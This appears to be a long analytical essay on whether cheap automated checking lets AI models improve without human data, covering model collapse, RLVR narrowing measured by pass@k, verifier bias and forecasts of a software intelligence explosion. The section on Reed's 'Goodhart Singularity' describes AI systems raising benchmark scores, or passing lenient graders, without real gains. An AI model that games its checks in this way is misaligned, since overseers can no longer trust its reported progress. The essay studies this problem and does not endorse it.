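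This is good evidence that checking can prevent collapse, but it doesn't show a model improving without more human data. The strongest verifier was trained on 120 times as many real digits as the generator was, and it passed on some of that information by accepting and rejecting images.

Their test with a language model has the same feature. A model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept those most similar to human-written ones. Its score rose for several rounds and levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting point for 15 rounds, so in this case there was little collapse to prevent.

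### What a biased verifier means for AI research

A proof checker has essentially no bias about whether a proof is valid. It doesn't compare the proof with a preferred one, so a model can learn to write better proofs than any person without the checker holding it back. The theory that models converge to their verifier is most worrying for judges that reward resemblance to their own idea of a good answer, such as a model that rates research plans or a rubric taken from a published paper.

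Test suites are somewhere in between. A program can pass even if it is far better than anything its testers could write, but qualities the tests don't cover may get worse over many rounds of training. For example, the model may stop writing careful error handling if that handling slows programs down.

Developers can reduce this problem by improving the verifier as the model improves. In the example above, if new experiments moved the verifier's value from 11 to 10.2, further rounds would move the model to 10.2 too. The pace of improvement then depends partly on how quickly developers can find and correct the verifier's mistakes, which for research may require expensive experiments. Davidson describes a related limit, the "human-quality ceiling", which is the best data a company can get from human experts and the things they have built.

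### Better answers, but less variety

A model can become more accurate while its outputs become less varied. This narrowing differs from model collapse, in which the model gets worse at its task or drifts away from the data it was meant to learn. Narrowing is a more natural worry than collapse for RLVR, which deliberately makes some outputs rarer. Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which repeatedly selecting outputs by reward produces a model that scores perfectly but has lost most of its diversity, because it gives only the highest-reward outputs.

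Researchers usually study narrowing with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems solved in this way, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly have solved both, while the trained model solves only the first. Average pass@128 has therefore fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

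Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared pre-trained base models with the same models after RLVR. The mathematics experiments used Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RLVR-trained models were better at pass@1 in every case, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its RLVR-trained version at k = 128.

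Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain most of the base models' success, although a model that makes hundreds of attempts may get the right number from bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read through the successful attempts at the hardest solvable problems in two mathematics benchmarks. On the easier benchmark, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but Yue and colleagues report the same crossover in coding, where passing every test by luck is very hard.

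They also found that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

If this conclusion held generally, it would be a serious problem for the feedback loop. The loop works only if training enables the model to solve, at least occasionally, some problems it couldn't solve before, so that the next round has new successes to reinforce. A model that only gets more reliable at what it could already do will run out of new successes.

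Even then, RLVR would be valuable where checking is expensive. A researcher who can afford only one training run needs the first idea to be good and gains little from knowing that the 200th would have worked. Narrowing matters more when a developer can make and check thousands of attempts, as in formal mathematics. There, the base model's greater variety might be more useful than the trained model's reliability.

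### Does RLVR add ability?

The strength of this conclusion depends on what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even typing random tokens would eventually solve any problem, given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical. So the claim is about problems that a base model can solve within about a thousand tries, and it's harder to draw conclusions about problems that take more.

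*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, usually from easier to harder. To see why it might help, suppose a hard problem takes two steps, and a base model gets each one right 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is about 1.3%. RLVR on the hard problem alone would almost never produce a success to reinforce. But a developer could first train the model on easier problems that need only one of the steps. If its success rate on each step rises to 50%, it will solve the hard problem a quarter of the time, and its pass@128 will be close to 100%.

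By the pass@128 standard, this training has added an ability. The base model could already do both steps, and would very probably have found the full solution in 100,000 attempts, but that doesn't matter much in practice. Much human research also consists of combining known techniques in ways nobody had tried.

The two papers may not contradict each other. Yue and colleagues tested the methods of early 2025 and called for better ones, including longer training and tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns. Their results are strong evidence that checking answers doesn't automatically extend what a model can do, but much weaker evidence that it can't do so, especially for models since trained on a wide range of tasks of increasing difficulty.

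### Which experiments resemble real training?

AI companies publish little about their current training data, so comparisons with their practice are necessarily rough.

| Experiment | What happens to the human data | Check on the outputs | Similarity to what companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, main version | Discarded after the first round | None | Low |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation | Original data kept | None | Fairly high for text scraped from the web |
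| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Rewritten by models, with fresh human text added | None | Moderate |
| Yi and colleagues | Used for the first model and the verifier | Imperfect verifier | High in method, low in scale |
| Yue and colleagues | Used in pre-training, before RLVR | Answer key or tests | High in method, but with small models and short tasks |

No company has an obvious reason to throw away its human text. Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues presume that such datasets were accumulating both human and machine text. A company could also go back to an old dataset if a new one made its model worse. The risk of collapse as machine text gradually spreads across the web therefore looks manageable, although that text could make rare knowledge harder to learn.

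RLVR resembles the dangerous case in that the model makes new attempts at every step and training usually discards the old ones. Yet R1-Zero got much better at mathematics over 10,400 such steps. One difference is that an answer key graded every attempt. Another is that each step slightly adjusts the existing weights, whereas the statistician in the height example starts again from only the latest sample. Developers can also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which helps preserve what it learned from human text.

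Narrowing is harder for outsiders to rule out. Testing for it requires many attempts by both the trained model and its base model, and companies that sell access to their best models rarely release the base versions.

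## What does cheap checking change in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's forecast, published with Forethought in March 2025, doesn't treat data as a separate input. They attribute AI progress to hardware and software, and count nearly everything other than chips as software, including architectures, training algorithms, scaffolds and techniques for getting high-quality training data. They extrapolate from the past rate of software progress, which assumes that better data will keep arriving after AI systems have taken over the research. Cheap checking is relevant because it is one of the main ways those systems could get better data without people.

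### When does each step take less time than the last?

Eth and Davidson explain the basic dynamic with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of software performance doubles the number of researchers. One researcher achieves the first doubling in two months, with two papers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need 4.5 months for the third. Progress slows down because improvements get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes 75% as long as the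 one before, the times (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …) add up to eight months, after which the software would in theory be infinitely good. In reality, physical limits would slow progress first.

The general version uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes this many times as long as the last:

2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but slowing progress can still be fast. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

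Epoch AI's median estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because an explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware, and the lower range includes both values that lead to an explosion and values at which progress fizzles out.

These estimates also come from a period when people supplied much of the data. Davidson now thinks it quite plausible that better data explains a large share of the measured efficiency gains. If so, r partly reflects how easily companies could collect good material from the web and from experts, and r could fall when that material runs out.

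### Time to train the next model

Many software improvements help only after someone trains a new model with them. A frontier training run took about three months in early 2025. Some ideas can't be tested reliably at a smaller scale, so a frontier run is also the most expensive kind of check. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates the delay from retraining in two ways.

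The simpler estimate starts from Davidson's guess that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before its pace of improvement doubles. With retraining, the AI systems also have to halve the length of a training run, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

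Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives a much longer delay. It begins when AI has just taken over all the research and software is improving about ten times as fast as today. Half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuously retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the spreadsheet model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
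|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes roughly three times as long as it would without retraining. The two estimates differ because the simpler one assumes companies will have gradually shortened their training runs as progress sped up, whereas in the spreadsheet research is already ten times faster but a run still takes 100 days. A long delay is therefore more likely if full automation arrives suddenly.

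Progress still accelerates in both cases, because training runs keep getting shorter. This assumes companies can spread a run over enough chips to finish it sooner. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. On the other hand, both estimates leave out improvements that don't require a new model, such as better prompts.

### When the human data runs out

In the Forethought essay of September 2026, Davidson examines data separately and distinguishes between shortages of quantity, where the company needs more data of a kind it already has; quality, where it needs better demonstrations of the same skills; and coverage, where some skills are missing from the data altogether.

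He is least worried about the quantity of data. Software progress largely means getting the same capabilities from less computing and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. But generating data uses computing, the resource that stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Transformer reports that, by some guesses, data generation takes up around 20% of companies' research computing. If that share rose to 40%, the computing left for everything else would fall by a quarter.

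Quality is a bigger problem because of the human-quality ceiling, the limit on how good the data people supply can be. So far, companies have mostly improved their data by moving it closer to this ceiling. They filter out bad text, turn complex software into RL environments and pay experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training.

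Above the ceiling, there are no better examples to collect. An AI system would have to either think for a long time to produce a demonstration better than any it had seen, or build environments that teach it to write better software than any that exists. Davidson expects this to be slower, but still possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

As with verifier bias, the ceiling should therefore matter little when the check is for proofs or program speed, and a lot when it rewards resemblance to human work. Davidson also points out that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

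Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion to begin around when a company's AI systems could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers could. The AI systems would outnumber the researchers, work faster and know more, but would probably still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

Today's models know how the Transformer works because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI systems invent something equally important, no such material will exist. Adding their own paper about it to the next model's training data would help only a little, since models learn a technique from many varied examples. AI systems might therefore be worse than people at using techniques that AI invented, even if they match people at using techniques that people invented. Davidson calls the burden of dealing with this the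 "paradigm tax".

A company could teach its AI systems a new technique by generating a large and varied body of material about it, or by developing training methods that need fewer examples. This work would slow progress, but so would skipping promising techniques because they are too different from the old ones.

Cheap checking would probably reduce part of this tax. A model could write thousands of programs that use the new technique, run them, and train on the ones that work. It would learn less about when the technique is a bad choice, because finding that out may require comparing full training runs.

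Davidson concludes that data shortages are unlikely to stop an explosion from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He bases this on judgement rather than a calculation. He is less confident about the period before the explosion, when the need for specialised data could significantly delay automation.

Such a delay could also make an explosion less likely. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches its limits. If companies automate research later, after finding more of the available improvements, r is more likely to be below 1 already.

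### Does a constant handicap stop acceleration?

Davidson mainly argues that losing human data makes every step in AI capability harder by about the same amount. Going from human level to somewhat above it takes longer without human examples, but so does the next step. So if each step would otherwise have taken less time than the one before, it still will.

Suppose the first step takes 4 months and each later step takes 0.75 times as long as the last. The total is 4 / (1 − 0.75), or 16 months. If every step takes 1.5 times as long, the total is 24 months, but progress still accelerates because each step still takes 0.75 times as long as the last.

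If the handicap instead grows 1.4-fold with each step, each step takes 0.75 × 1.4, or 1.05, times as long as the last, so progress slows. A third possibility is that each step includes some work of fixed length, such as an experiment that always takes a month.

| Handicap | Length of fifth step | First five steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 1.9 months | 18 months | 24 months |
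| Grows 1.2-fold per step | 2.6 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| Grows 1.4-fold per step | 4.9 months | 22 months | No end |
| One extra month per step | 2.3 months | 17 months | No end |

In this example, progress keeps accelerating if the handicap grows by less than a third per step, though growth below that rate can still cause a long delay. If there is no handicap at first, it must grow by less than about 17% per step to keep the total within Davidson's limit of double the original length. If each step instead takes one extra month, progress speeds up at first and then settles at slightly more than a month per step, which is fast but not an explosion.

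The handicap matters much less over the first few steps. Even when it grows 1.4-fold per step, the first five steps take 22 months instead of 12. If each step is a large improvement, five steps could still be enough to transform AI.

So it matters a great deal whether checking gets harder as models improve. For some tasks it doesn't. Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, and a clock can time any program. More efficient training even reduces the compute that experiments need.

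Other checks do get harder. A verifier may catch far fewer of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's, as Gupta and Joshi's survey showed. Noisy experiments also need many more runs when the remaining improvements are small.

Models may get better at checking too. Davidson holds the handicap constant, which amounts to assuming that verifiers improve about as fast as the models they grade. That seems reasonable for code, where a better programmer can usually write better tests. It's harder to defend for choosing research questions, because a more capable model still has to wait to find out whether a research programme was worthwhile.

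The handicap might also grow for a while and then level off. Just above human level, experts and existing benchmarks would still be somewhat useful, but less so with each step. Once they were no use at all, this source of difficulty would stop growing, and progress could start accelerating again. This is probably the best way to defend Davidson's conclusion without assuming that the handicap is constant from the start. Nobody seems to have directly measured how fast the handicap grows, and the outcome is very sensitive to it.

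### An AI that only improves on its benchmarks

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that an AI system cut off from the world could appear to be exploding in intelligence without becoming much more useful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The system would keep raising its benchmark scores, but the gains wouldn't carry over to work outside the company.

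Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise. Code is unusual because the text people have written is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job. Reed compares training on that material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

A company could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed sees two obstacles. One is that the AI couldn't tell whether it was really improving. Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If automatic graders are that unreliable for code, a simulated test of running a restaurant or a country would probably be worse.

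The other obstacle is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will buy at a given price until someone offers it to them, so even a perfect simulator would lack the inputs it needs. Reed presents this argument as more speculative. It is strongest for business and politics, and much weaker for mathematics or for making a program faster.

In reply, Davidson distinguishes trained models from learning algorithms. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people can learn string theory. An isolated AI would therefore need to find an algorithm that learns new jobs quickly, without having to master every job in advance. It would then use real data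 to learn each one.

He also suggests that it could check such an algorithm by developing it on one set of digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, along with a few real-world tasks. For instance, an algorithm developed on code and mathematics might have to learn accounting software, a government computer system and an online game. Good results on all these tests would be some evidence that the algorithm would work elsewhere.

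After that, real data might not take long to collect. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, an AI system would have more than 300 years of experience of that job. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. He acknowledges that companies might refuse to share their data or be slow to adopt the technology.

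The distinction is a good answer to the claim that practice on code produces only better coders. Davidson's examples, AlphaZero and Transformers, show that one algorithm can learn many things if it has enough examples and feedback. They are weaker evidence that an algorithm can learn quickly, because AlphaZero played enormous numbers of games with known rules and a clear winner, and Transformers need a great deal of data in every field where they work.

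Reed doubts that an isolated AI could compare learning algorithms without a diverse set of real problems. Davidson's test partly addresses this doubt, since the range of digital tasks is enormous. But tasks that a computer can check tend to give quick and clear feedback. An algorithm could do well on all of them and still learn badly from a job whose results take two years to arrive and depend partly on luck.

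Their disagreement is mostly about what happens after AI has become very good at AI research. Within AI research, the company has direct access to the real task, and Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from using its own coding tools. (Reed separately objects that the tacit skills of research will also take a long time to learn.) But a company still has to decide whether its new model is better than its old one, and if it relies mainly on benchmarks, Goodhart's law could distort the research loop too.

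### How strong are the feedback loops now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI's contribution to research is already enough to sustain acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. Three numbers determine whether this happens:

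- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

Progress accelerates if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the third number at about 6.5 on that scale. For progress to accelerate, the second number then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

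The actual gain per point seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported being four times as productive with AI, while early studies found no clear benefit. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loops are not currently strong enough, although the loops seem to be getting stronger. The benefit from the latest few points could also be larger than the average.

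This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole training process. Substituting that estimate alone would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. But the threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than they assume. That is a real possibility, since OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. In METR (2026), two of the paper's coauthors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

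They treat data as one of several possible bottlenecks but don't estimate how much a shortage would weaken the loop. They think that filtering pre-training text probably gives a one-time boost, but that companies may be able to keep expanding the supply of data for later training by automating its production.

Cheap checking has a clearer effect on which improvements AI makes first. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in areas such as running models more efficiently, where checks take few resources, than in designing architectures, where they take many. Progress could therefore speed up but soon slow again, because Amdahl's law limits the gain from improving only one part of training. If that part uses half of the computing, improving it can at most double training's efficiency.

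They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while its other abilities improve much more slowly. This resembles Reed's scenario, except that the progress is real within that area and might eventually spread to others. The Epoch Capabilities Index would not distinguish the two well, because it consists of benchmark scores.

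AI systems can run out of good ideas even when their results are easy to check. In a METR experiment reported in the paper, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns fell much more slowly, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The comparison is rough, because the agents' results come from a single run and the human cost comes from interviews. But it gives a reason to doubt that a model can turn any amount of computing into progress as long as it can check its results.

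Outside a software intelligence explosion, better AI could also earn money that pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop in a simple simulation. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. A software feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration on fixed hardware might therefore sustain it in a growing economy, though more slowly, because chips take time to build.
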